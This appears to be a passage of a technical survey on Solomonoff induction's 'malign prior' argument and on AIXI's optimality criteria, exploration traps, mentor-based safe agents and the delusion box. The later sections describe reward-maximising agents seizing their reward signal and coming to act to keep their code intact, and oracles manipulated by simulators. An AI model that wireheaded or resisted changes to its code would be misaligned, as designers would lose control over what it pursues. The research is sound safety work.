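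With enough data, the honest program must win if the user finds out about each mistake and survives it, because a definite false prediction eliminates the malign program that made it. But inhabitants of a malign program who understand the bound could save their false prediction for a decision that nobody can reverse. In the comments under Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one participant adds that the inhabitants could also make false predictions about actions the user is unlikely to take. If they falsely predict that opening the gates will wreck the dam, the operator will leave the gates shut and never learn that the prediction was false. The same participant might have paid $400 for a post explaining how error bounds could rule this out.

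The error bound may not apply once people act on the forecasts, because the data then depend on the predictor, and the process that generates the data may no longer be computable.

### Counting the bits

Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so whether the malign programs outweigh the honest one depends on their lengths. The honest program has to specify our universe and then locate the camera in it. Specifying the coordinates of one litre of space in the observable universe takes about 280 bits, and the program also needs a starting time and a rule for converting the sensor's state into zeros and ones. There may be shorter ways to specify the camera's location, but the people who built the camera didn't try to make one possible.

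The inhabitants of the other universe can choose the place that is easiest to find. They also have to choose our sequence from all those they might copy. In the comments under Michael Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Christiano estimates that this choice takes as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of predictions they want to influence, or about 30 bits for a billion predictions.

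Xu estimates how many bytes it takes to specify a suitable universe, using Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Programmers who compete to write short code have specified the rules in as few as 6 bytes. Xu allows 8 more for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals, for a total of 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. The guess for the starting pattern is the weakest. Researchers know of a ten-cell pattern that grows forever, but nobody has seen intelligence evolve in the Game of Life.

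Xu guesses that the observations behind an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information. That is plenty to specify a universe whose inhabitants would care about that decision. But an honest program of the same length would do equally well, and Xu does not estimate how much of the megabyte the malign program could save.

One reason to expect the effect to be small is that there are far more complicated universes than simple ones, so the inhabitants of a simple universe would have to divide their influence among a vast number of targets. Xu replies that they would ignore most targets and concentrate on the users, perhaps one in a million or one in a billion, whose universal machine happens to give the inhabitants' universe a short description, and on the one decision in a thousand that is important. This would save them between 30 and 40 bits.

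Cohen compared the malign reasoners with a different rival. A program might search directly for sequences that people use to make important decisions, and output one of them without simulating anybody who wants to deceive. Cohen guessed that this would take 30 bits, and itemised the cost of the malign alternative:

| What has to happen | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoners evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
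| The program has not yet begun its output | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly where it will read | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy sequences that matter to others | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to mislead | 5 | 1–12 |

The best guesses add up to 96 bits, which would make the direct search about 70 billion billion times as probable. The ranges are Cohen's 50 per cent intervals for what the best guess would be after another hour's thought. Their lower ends add up to 47 bits, while the range for the direct search goes up to 100 bits, so the order could easily be reversed. However, Cohen expects the errors to go in the same direction.

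Christiano objected that a program could instead search for signals that reasoners had made in order to be found, and that this would probably be simpler than searching for important decisions. Cohen then lowered the third item from 40 bits to 25. Christiano also pointed out that the last two items imply that only one civilisation in a million would try to influence predictors, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible. The two never agreed on a total.

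### Writing on a tape that nobody can see

Cohen mainly objects that the inhabitants could not know what to write. In the standard definition of the universal prior, a machine calculates on work tapes and writes its results on a separate output tape, which it never reads. A simulated universe exists on the work tapes, and nothing on the output tape can affect it. Its inhabitants might discover all their laws of physics and still have no evidence about which events the machine records. In Cohen's example, a machine with ten internal states has 80 output instructions with three options each, which gives more than 10^38 possible output rules. For each machine that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally probable machine that writes a 0.

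Cohen concludes that the inhabitants could do little more than make their own world develop the way they want observers to think worlds develop. Inhabitants who wanted observers to believe that virtue is rewarded could reward virtuous people. But this would mean changing the most complex and valuable parts of their society for a tiny chance of influencing anyone.

Christiano replied that the honest hypothesis has the same difficulty. A program that simulates our universe also needs an unusual output rule to record what one camera sees. The inhabitants of the other universe would at least be trying to make their message easy to read, and could write it in many places at once, for example in star-sized clumps of matter or bursts of high-energy light.

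They also wouldn't have to know which symbol means 1. Suppose they encode ones and zeros as two frequencies of light, and the machine reads them the wrong way round. The sequence is then inverted and fails to match the user's data, so the predictor rules out the program long before the important decision. A wrong guess wastes their effort but doesn't push the prediction in the wrong direction.

The inhabitants could also reduce their effort by letting chance decide whether to act. If they go ahead in only 1 per cent of cases, they lose about 7 bits. Christiano argues that this loss would often matter little to them. If malign programs were a thousand times as probable as the honest one, they would have 99.9 per cent of the weight, and halving their probability would still leave them with 99.8 per cent. Xu suggests a similar solution for the inhabitants of a hundred universes who have conflicting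 aims and whose efforts would otherwise cancel out. Those in each universe could act with a probability of 1 per cent.

Cohen eventually granted that the inhabitants would not be completely ignorant. A program that reads from their world is more likely to output a particular string if they write that string somewhere. But Cohen still thought this gave them extremely little control, and Christiano still thought they had an overwhelming advantage over a camera whose makers had never considered the matter.

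### Predicting the users of an uncomputable prior

The inhabitants also need to know what the users of the prior will do. They live in a computable universe, so they can't run Solomonoff induction or simulate anybody who does. They could simulate people who use a computable substitute, but those people would want answers within a reasonable time, so their substitute would probably penalise slow programs, and few programs are slower than one that waits for life to evolve. On this view, the inhabitants can influence only the true prior, whose users they can't predict.

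A similar problem arises if the substitute does include the program that runs their world. To find out what the substitute will predict, they would have to simulate a computation that contains a simulation of themselves. Their simulation would always run more slowly than their own world, so by the time it reached the moment they wanted to influence, that moment would already have passed.

These objections assume that the inhabitants need an exact simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can often guess which arguments will impress the ministers without simulating the government and the other nine experts. It is unclear how well such shortcuts would work with the universal prior, and nobody has proved a theorem about it.

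Christiano has in mind users who reason about the prior without ever running its programs, as a mathematician reasons about an infinite set. He says in the discussion with Cohen that such users would only imagine the other civilisation. The argument therefore depends on decision theory, because the civilisation's members must regard their choices as affecting what a distant reasoner concludes about them. If only a few civilisations think this way, the malign programs have less weight, and if none do, the argument fails.

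Penalising slow programs might make the prior safer, but it would also give less weight to honest simulations of large universes. Xu doubts even the safety benefit, because some universes could contain reasoners who evolve and think very fast.

### Should a good predictor take the simulators seriously?

If programs of this kind do have most of the weight, one possible conclusion is that the prior is right and the users are probably in a simulation. Wyeth used to think so. If a correct method of reasoning gives a high probability to beings who will interfere with the world, we should expect interference too, and it would be odd to call the prediction an attack.

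David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that a predictor can be manipulated even if it doesn't use the universal prior. In his example, humanity builds a superintelligent oracle that always gives its honest best prediction, and asks it whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or give in to its territorial demands. The oracle has good reason to believe that for every real crisis of this kind there are 999 simulated ones, and that the simulators make war end in disaster in all of them. It must therefore predict disaster with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent if humanity fights. If the humans are in the real world and give in, they surrender territory because of simulations that somebody else ran, and they never find out how the war would have gone.

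Some commenters on Wyeth's post see manipulation as a problem for decision theory rather than for the prior. They argue that the humans, or the oracle, should refuse to be influenced, since nobody would bother to simulate people who ignore simulators. Others reply that an agent needs a picture of its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and it gets this picture from its prior. A malign hypothesis would seem to the agent like an ordinary belief about what its actions will lead to.

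Wyeth changed his mind in 2025, after conversations with several researchers, especially Sam Eisenstat. The universal prior does not favor hypotheses in which the data reach a predictor over ones in which they come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. But we know that whatever makes predictions about our universe is part of it. A non-adversarial program needs extra bits to specify that the data come from the sensors of someone who makes decisions, whereas adversaries who only care about decision makers need almost none. Their advantage therefore comes partly from the prior leaving out something we know, so we need not accept the probability it assigns to the simulators.

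Wyeth also discusses a calculation by Wei Dai, who assumes that the real world and the adversaries' universe have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. The honest program consists of the laws, the real world's starting conditions and a pointer to the right planet. The malign program consists of the laws, the other starting conditions and a pointer to one simulation. It doesn't need a description of the simulators' technology, because that develops by itself. Dai concludes that the two programs are about equally long, and that a trillion simulations together would far outweigh the real world. Wyeth denies that the number of simulations multiplies their weight. Pointing to one of a trillion simulations takes about 40 bits more than pointing to one if it were the only one, so all of them together weigh about as much as a single simulation.

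A reviewer commenting under Xu's article also blames the missing predictor, but thinks the danger is much more general. In the reviewer's example, a being of godlike intelligence wakes up in a chalk circle, surrounded by wizards who want it to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not someone ordinary, such as a milkmaid. Simulators would have good reason to focus on the most powerful mind in the story, so the hypothesis that they exist explains the being's position better than the laws of physics do. The reviewer argues that any sufficiently capable reasoner is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations and has hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. A different prior would not protect it, because each honest hypothesis would still need extra rules to connect the physical world with what the reasoner sees.

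Another commenter thought this was unlike human reasoning and was confident that no argument about other universes could persuade him to stab his family. The reviewer replied that people accept cutting someone open with a scalpel for that person's own good, and have done stranger things because they believed in heaven and hell.

Wyeth now thinks that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but still doubts that it works. The adversaries' universe must be simple, yet have enough computing power to run the simulations. Life must evolve there fairly early, because specifying a very late time could take too many bits. Its inhabitants must care a lot about other mathematical universes, and they may have to coordinate with rivals whom they cannot simulate. The threat should also fade over time. Only a few moments have short descriptions, so the moments at which an intervention takes few bits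 to specify become rarer, and a predictor that keeps observing no interventions should eventually reject the hypothesis that it is in that kind of simulation. This could take many years, and the danger would be greatest around important decisions. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

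## In what sense is AIXI the best possible agent?

AIXI faces a harder problem than a forecaster, who finds out whether it rained regardless of her prediction. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never learn that another action would have earned more reward. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Theorists have proposed several criteria that could make this claim precise.

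Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and write V(π, ν) for the value of policy π in environment ν, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. Let ξ be the mixture of all computable environments, each with a weight w(ν) of about 2^(−K(ν)), where K is Kolmogorov complexity. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in this mixture:

AIXI = arg max V(π, ξ) = arg max Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν),

where "arg max" picks out the policy π that makes the expression largest.

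AIXI has no separate rule for exploration. It explores when it expects the information to pay for itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions, which we can picture as levers. The left lever always pays 1/2. The right lever pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the right lever never paying, 1/4 to its paying from the start, and the rest to later starting steps. Each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Always pulling the left lever has a value of 0.5. Trying the right lever once, and staying with it only if it pays, has a value of at least

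0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the agent should explore. But if it tries the right lever at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the lever will never pay rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent then pulls the left lever for ever, even if the right one starts paying at step 101.

### A measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of a policy π is

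Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where μ runs over all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Simpler environments again count for more. Deep Blue scores badly because it can only play chess, and chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would score higher, since it makes some progress almost everywhere.

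Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits these four numbers and continues with 58, but the expected answer is 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging a decision maker across a wide range of environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them.

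AIXI has the highest possible Υ(π) score, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents it as the upper bound on intelligence in this sense. But Υ(π) is the quantity that AIXI maximises by definition, apart from details such as how to discount later rewards. Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. We therefore learn nothing new about AIXI from its top score, which supports AIXI only if there are independent reasons to think that the measure captures intelligence.

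Hutter showed that no agent, including AIXI, can do about as well in every environment as an agent that knew the environment beforehand. Suppose there are two doors. In one environment, the left door leads to heaven, a reward of 1 forever, and the right door leads to hell, a reward of 0 forever. In another environment, the doors are swapped. Whichever door an agent picks first, it gets 0 forever in one of these environments, where an agent that knew the environment would have got 1 forever.

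Even when no mistake can trap it permanently, an agent can't have an error bound as good as Solomonoff's. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for one particular 20-bit password and 0 for anything else. There are about a million such passwords, and an agent may try all the others before the correct one, whatever order it uses. The number of errors can therefore grow like 2^K, where K is the complexity of the environment. Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error of a predictor is about 7 for a process with a 20-bit program.

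### Every policy is Pareto optimal

If no agent can be best in every environment, a weaker standard is Pareto optimality, which requires that no other agent do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter (2002) proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter (2015) then proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is.

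However foolish a policy is, no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in one. A rival to the policy of always going left, for example, must differ from it somewhere. Suppose the rival goes right after a certain history of ten steps, which both policies can produce. One possible environment replays the observations and rewards of those ten steps, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the eleventh action is "left" and 0 if it is anything else. Both policies get the same rewards for the first ten steps, but after that the policy of always going left gets the maximum and the rival gets nothing, so the rival does worse in this environment.

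The environment can be specified by a list of ten steps and one action, so it is computable even if the policy it favours is not. It also has a finite number of states, so the same construction works in much smaller classes of environments. Every policy has what Leike and Hutter call "buddy environments", and any rival does worse in at least one of them. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, so the theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal does not distinguish it from an agent that never moves.

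### The best average, but under which prior?

AIXI maximises a weighted average of reward over all environments, which is a much more demanding criterion, but the weights depend on the universal machine. In Solomonoff induction, changing the machine changes the error bound only by a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. They described two priors that are universal, meaning they give every computable environment some weight, but that make AIXI behave absurdly.

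The indifference prior applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, left and right. The machine first reads m bits of its program, one for each step. Wherever the bit is 1, it swaps left and right before passing the agent's action to an ordinary environment. The program's bits are fair coin tosses, so at each step the action is as likely to be swapped as not, and the agent can't use the past to predict the next swap. Every policy therefore has the same value and is optimal for this prior. The example is rather artificial, because the machine has no program of m bits or fewer, and the agent's indifference ends if its lifetime is extended while the machine stays the same.

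The dogmatic prior is more worrying. It is built from any computable policy π, a small number ε and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. The environment ν behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior gives weight 1/2 to ν and ε/2 to ξ. This is allowed because the weights of a universal prior may add up to less than 1, and every computable environment still has some weight.

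Let ε be 0.1. The weights of ν and ξ are 0.5 and 0.05, so ν is ten times as probable as ξ. Suppose π earns an average reward of 1/3 and the agent's beliefs reflect this.

| | Value in ν (probability 10/11) | Value in ξ (probability 1/11) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow π | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Deviate | 0 | at most 1 | at most 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |

Deviating is worth at most 0.09, even if it would lead straight to heaven in the ordinary mixture, so the agent follows π. Experience doesn't change this, because ν and ξ make identical predictions as long as the agent obeys, and the odds stay at ten to one. The agent deviates only if it comes to expect so little from π that it has almost nothing to lose.

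In a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong averages 1/3 per bit. An AIXI with the dogmatic prior for this policy keeps following it. An agent that guesses at random does better, getting half the bits right, even though AIXI contains everything that Solomonoff induction needs to predict the sequence. The error disappears if the agent cares only about the next reward. When the policy's guess is almost certainly wrong, the agent then expects almost no reward from following it, so it tries the other guess and discovers that no punishment follows. Looking further ahead makes the agent perform worse, because it expects to lose more future reward if it deviates from the policy.

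The dogmatic prior can also trap AIXI in a pointless loop, or keep it pulling the worst lever on a row of slot machines, provided that the loop or lever gives some reward. The machine that defines the prior need not be very unusual. With ε at 0.1, it can run any program of the ordinary machine with only four extra bits. Four extra bits raise the bound on a Solomonoff predictor's total squared error by about 1.4, but they can determine whether AIXI learns a task or never tries it.

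Some computable policies score close to the minimum on the ordinary intelligence measure. One such policy uses a table of the first few thousand actions of an agent that minimises its expected reward. Later actions barely affect the score because future rewards are heavily discounted. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI copy such a policy, so some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Changing the machine used for the score can also give an unchanged AIXI a low score. Suppose that AIXI's first action is "left", and that the new machine puts 99.9 per cent of the weight on an environment in which "left" leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Finally, every computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.

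So AIXI has the top score only if the same machine defines both AIXI and the measure. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence. They suggest avoiding machines like these, for example by requiring short translations to and from a reference machine, but somebody would still have to choose the reference machine, and researchers have not found a natural one.

### Optimal in the long run

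Perhaps the choice of prior stops mattering once the agent has enough experience. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proposed two criteria for optimality in the long run. Both compare the value of the agent's policy from now on with the best value any policy could still achieve from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to zero in every computable environment, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over its life so far does so too.

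Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that it is not, because AIXI, like the agent with the two levers, eventually stops exploring.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that neither AIXI nor any other deterministic policy, meaning one that never chooses at random, can meet the strong criterion. Suppose that "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 0, with each reward counting for 0.9 times the one before. Going down three times in a row cuts the agent's value from 0.5 to about 0.36 at most, so a strongly optimal policy must stop doing this after some step T. Now suppose instead that, after T, the third "down" in a row pays 1, and so does every later "down". An agent that switched to going down would have a value of 0.81. An agent following the original policy never discovers this, because everything it sees is the same as before, so its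 value never rises above 0.5.

An agent can escape this proof by choosing at random. If it explores at step t with probability 1/t, it will explore infinitely often even though the probability tends to zero, so there is no step T after which exploration has certainly ended. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this to construct Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length, and the more information it expects to gain from one, the more likely it is to begin it. Since there is only a finite amount to learn, its exploration probability tends to zero. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, provided that it doesn't become more and more far-sighted over time. The strong criterion is therefore impossible only for deterministic policies,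 although *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) lists it as impossible.

The weak criterion was already achievable. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly falling threshold, and otherwise acts like AIXI. According to the theorem that Leike reports, it is weakly asymptotically optimal as long as the distance it looks ahead grows more slowly than its age. Another agent, which uses Thompson sampling, picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that this agent's expected gap from the best achievable value tends to zero, without needing BayesExp's condition on looking ahead.

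None of these agents is computable, which is partly unavoidable. For any computable deterministic policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses. The policy gets no reward there, for the same reason that any computable predictor fails on Putnam's sequence.

A more serious worry is how little the criteria require. The weak one allows infinitely many disasters if they become rare enough. An agent that acts terribly at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does so only 20 times in its first million steps, and the share of terrible steps shrinks towards zero. Both criteria also compare the agent with the best that is still possible from where it stands. An agent that has walked through the door to hell can do no better, so it counts as optimal from then on. Lattimore and Hutter saw this when they proposed the criteria, and thought it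 unavoidable when learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

### Agents that try everything

An agent can fall into a trap and still be asymptotically optimal, and the exploration that makes it optimal drives it into traps. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Cohen and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then, with probability 1, every possible event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible.

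The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it presses a red button a hundred times and then never again, though it keeps having the chance. There is a computable environment identical to the real one except that the 101st press leads to heaven. In that environment the agent would never notice the difference and would miss out on heaven for ever, so it isn't strongly optimal. The same argument applies to any finite, computable course of action. If one of these has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 1 in 23,000, and there is no limit on the number of attempts.

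The agent can survive only if, after some time, it never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring about its destruction with more than a negligible probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated and compare it to a patient in a mental hospital, where the staff know that even a pen gives people the capacity to destroy themselves. The weak criterion has a similar consequence, except that opportunities for destruction may continue if they take up a vanishing share of the time. Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampling agent try everything even if there is a heaven.

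Like the guarantees it concerns, the theorem is limited because it gives no time bound. An asymptotically optimal agent could do useful work for a billion years before its exploration destroyed it, but the criterion does not favour such an agent over one that destroys itself on the first day.

The danger is easy to calculate for AIQI, the agent Kim and Lee (2026) constructed in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. AIQI doesn't model its environment. It predicts how much reward will follow each action and takes the action with the best prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random. Kim and Lee proved that, under a technical assumption about its hypotheses, AIQI comes as close as one likes to strong asymptotic optimality. This was the first such proof for an agent without a model of its environment. Suppose that AIQI has four actions and explores 1 per cent of the time. Each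 action then has a probability of at least 1/400 at every step, so a fatal sequence of three actions has a probability of at least one in 64 million from any point. If that sequence remains available, AIQI will eventually carry it out.

One of the 2020 paper's three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a sufficient height. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump. AIXI may decide that the experiment isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable, which makes the failure Orseau discovered look more like good sense.

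### What can AIXI's defenders say?

In 2003 Hutter anticipated the view that AIXI is optimal by construction. Statisticians already treat simpler problems this way. For a row of slot machines with unknown chances of winning, the traditional Bayesian solution is to assume at first that every possible chance of winning is equally likely, and then maximise the expected winnings. Most people readily call the result optimal, although other approaches are possible. On this view, a theorem comparing AIXI with an agent that knows the true environment measures how much AIXI loses by not knowing it, and isn't a test of AIXI.

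Legg and Hutter support this with an example. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn, and asks "Yes or no?" You keep the note if you answer "yes" and lose it if you answer "no". By the thirteenth note you have learned to say "yes", but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. Somebody not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. We wouldn't call that person more intelligent, because intelligence means choosing well given what one knows.

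This is a good answer to the complaint that AIXI sometimes fails, but it doesn't justify the behaviour of the agent with the dogmatic prior. If we had good reason to be 91 per cent sure that disobedience led to hell, we would obey too. But the agent is that sure only because of the universal machine somebody chose for it. In the slot-machine problem, treating all chances as equally likely is at least a natural place to start. Occam's razor was supposed to provide a similar starting point for AIXI, but what counts as simple depends on the machine, so the razor can't be used to decide which machine to choose.

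AIXI also has a guarantee, called on-policy convergence, that its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth whichever machine is used. The agent that gets a third of the bits right will correctly expect to go on getting a third of them right. If its policy earns almost no reward, it will learn this too, and may then risk disobeying. But it isn't guaranteed to learn the value of anything it doesn't do. Accurate beliefs about what it will see are enough for a passive predictor, but an agent can have them and still be wrong about every alternative it rejects.

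Another defence is to restrict the environments. In an ergodic environment, the agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Hutter proved in 2002 that if some policy reaches the optimal average reward in the long run in every environment of a class, then the Bayesian agent whose prior covers that class does too. The class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, meets this condition. If the agent also looks further and further ahead over time, it is strongly asymptotically optimal. A dogmatic prior doesn't work here because hell isn't in the class. But the agent must assume from the start that no harm is permanent, and Cohen and colleagues warn that an agent built this way may fail catastrophically if the assumption is false.

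Alignment researchers have also discussed a supervised learning phase, in which an operator overrides the agent's controls before deployment and makes it take actions it would have avoided. This works immediately against the dogmatic prior above, because a single forced deviation followed by any reward above zero refutes the environment ν. But it is just as easy to define a prior under which the punishment applies only to deviations after training ends. Ten years of harmless deviations would then leave the odds at ten to one. Safe training also can't show whether some catastrophic action that the operator would never allow leads to enormous rewards. The training helps if the prior was fairly sensible to begin with, but nobody has said precisely how sensible it has to be.

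*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration to AIXI, for example by Thompson sampling. This removes the dependence on the prior in the long run, but the agent must then try everything.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Much of the work since 2020 no longer aims to match the best possible policy. Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent, Mentee, that never explores on its own initiative. When it expects to learn enough, it lets a mentor, possibly a human, choose the action. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. In a simple simulated environment where some mistakes are permanent, Mentee outperformed both the asymptotically optimal agents and its own rather weak mentor.

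*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a stronger guarantee under stronger assumptions. Its algorithm asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Even though some mistakes are permanent, its average shortfall compared with the best policy tends to zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks for help. The guarantee assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, which the class of all computable environments does not satisfy.

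*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that has no mentor but can abstain at any step, and whose mistakes may be irreparable. In the worst case, any algorithm that always acts in the first round has an infinite expected loss compared with the best policy. Plaut's algorithm acts only where it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic. If every situation is very unlike those it already understands, it has no safe way to learn.

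*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to AIXI and deliberately uses the fear that made the dogmatic agent so stubborn. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows rewards as low as −L. Suppose L is 99 and the agent is used to rewards near 1. An unfamiliar action with a 1 per cent chance of −99 for ever has an expected value of about 0, so the agent prefers what it knows. If even its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, it hands control to a mentor. It also hands over control at random to learn what the mentors know, with a probability that falls from 10 per cent at step 1,000 to 1 per cent at step one million.

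Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the share of steps on which this agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor tends to zero. They also proved that if a short enough program can recognise an event, the agent won't cause that event through its own planning before a mentor has caused it. For example, if no mentor has ever switched off a cooling pump, and a short enough program can detect a pump being switched off, the agent won't be the first to do it.

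The performance bound becomes informative only after a very long time. It limits a sum of squared gaps of at most 1 each, which can never exceed the number of steps, T. With L at 99, one term of the bound is 60,000 · T^(2/3), which is larger than T for the first 200 trillion steps, so the bound rules out nothing during that time. Lowering L shortens the wait but makes the agent less cautious. The safety result doesn't cover disasters that take a long program to recognise, and it is only as good as the mentors.

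## What does AIXI miss about reward, death and its own place in the world?

A perfect prior would remove the dogmatic agent's fear of hell, but AIXI would still aim to maximise a number that arrives through an input channel. It would also still be assumed to act on the world from outside, where nothing in the world can alter how it thinks.

### The delusion box

Designers reward an agent to get it to do something, but the agent can sometimes earn the reward without doing it. A robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will soon learn that driving in circles earns as much as exploring. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) takes this problem to its extreme with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. As part of each action, the agent writes a program for the box. The box runs the program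 on whatever the world sends and passes the result to the agent. The initial program copies its input unchanged.

Ring and Orseau asked which of four ideal agents, all built like AIXI but with different aims, would use the box. An agent that maximises reward, as AIXI does, would program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. The agent expects an average reward of at least P from using the box and at most P · r + (1 − P) from not using it, even if a world without the box would give the maximum reward. It will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 1/2, any P above 2/3 is enough.

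A goal-seeking agent wants to see evidence that it has reached some goal, and each step of delay halves the goal's value to it. Suppose three observations count as success and reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps. The box is then seven steps faster, so the agent will use it if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each correct prediction, would have the box show it something perfectly predictable forever. Both agents blind themselves to the world, whereas the reward-seeking agent can change only the reward and leave the rest of its view intact.

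The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which Ring and Orseau define as one that tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It learns only from observations it couldn't have predicted. Because it already knows what its own program will make the box show, it learns nothing from the box but can still learn from the world behind it. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau says that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge.

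These results are less secure than the theorems about AIXI in the previous section. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that Ring and Orseau's formal-looking arguments are not complete proofs. They argue only that a knowledge-seeker that already knows its environment will not use the box consistently. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the argument works if the box can't run random programs. A box that tossed coins could supply unpredictable observations forever. Orseau told MIRI that the 2011 agent had a similar weakness. It worked only in deterministic environments and might mistake noise for information, so it could watch a detuned television forever. He expected a newer version, developed with Lattimore and Hutter, to avoid this.

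In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proved that a knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal at exploring, for some ways of weighting the future. The agent needs no teacher, but it also takes no instructions, so it is of little use to someone who wants a particular job done.

An agent that maximises reward makes no mistake by using the box. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, calls taking control of the reward signal "almost by definition" the most rational thing such an agent can do. A better prior makes the problem worse for the designers, because the agent will discover the box sooner. The fault is in the criterion, which covers only the signal, while the designers cared about what the signal was supposed to measure.

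Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, changed the criterion so that the agent treats rewards as evidence about a utility function it has to learn. A constraint on the agent's actions removes the incentive to tamper with that evidence. They define the constraint in terms of the agent's beliefs, so nobody has to list the forbidden kinds of tampering. *Model-based Utility Functions* instead defines utility over the agent's model of the world. If the agent wants a clean room and its model includes the box, it can work out that a picture of a clean room leaves the real one dirty. However, somebody still has to identify which part of the agent's learned model represents the room.

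Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's program. Once the box gives the agent the maximum reward at every step, the agent can gain more only by running for more steps. They argue, for a simplified case, that the best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its code intact.

### Death as missing probability

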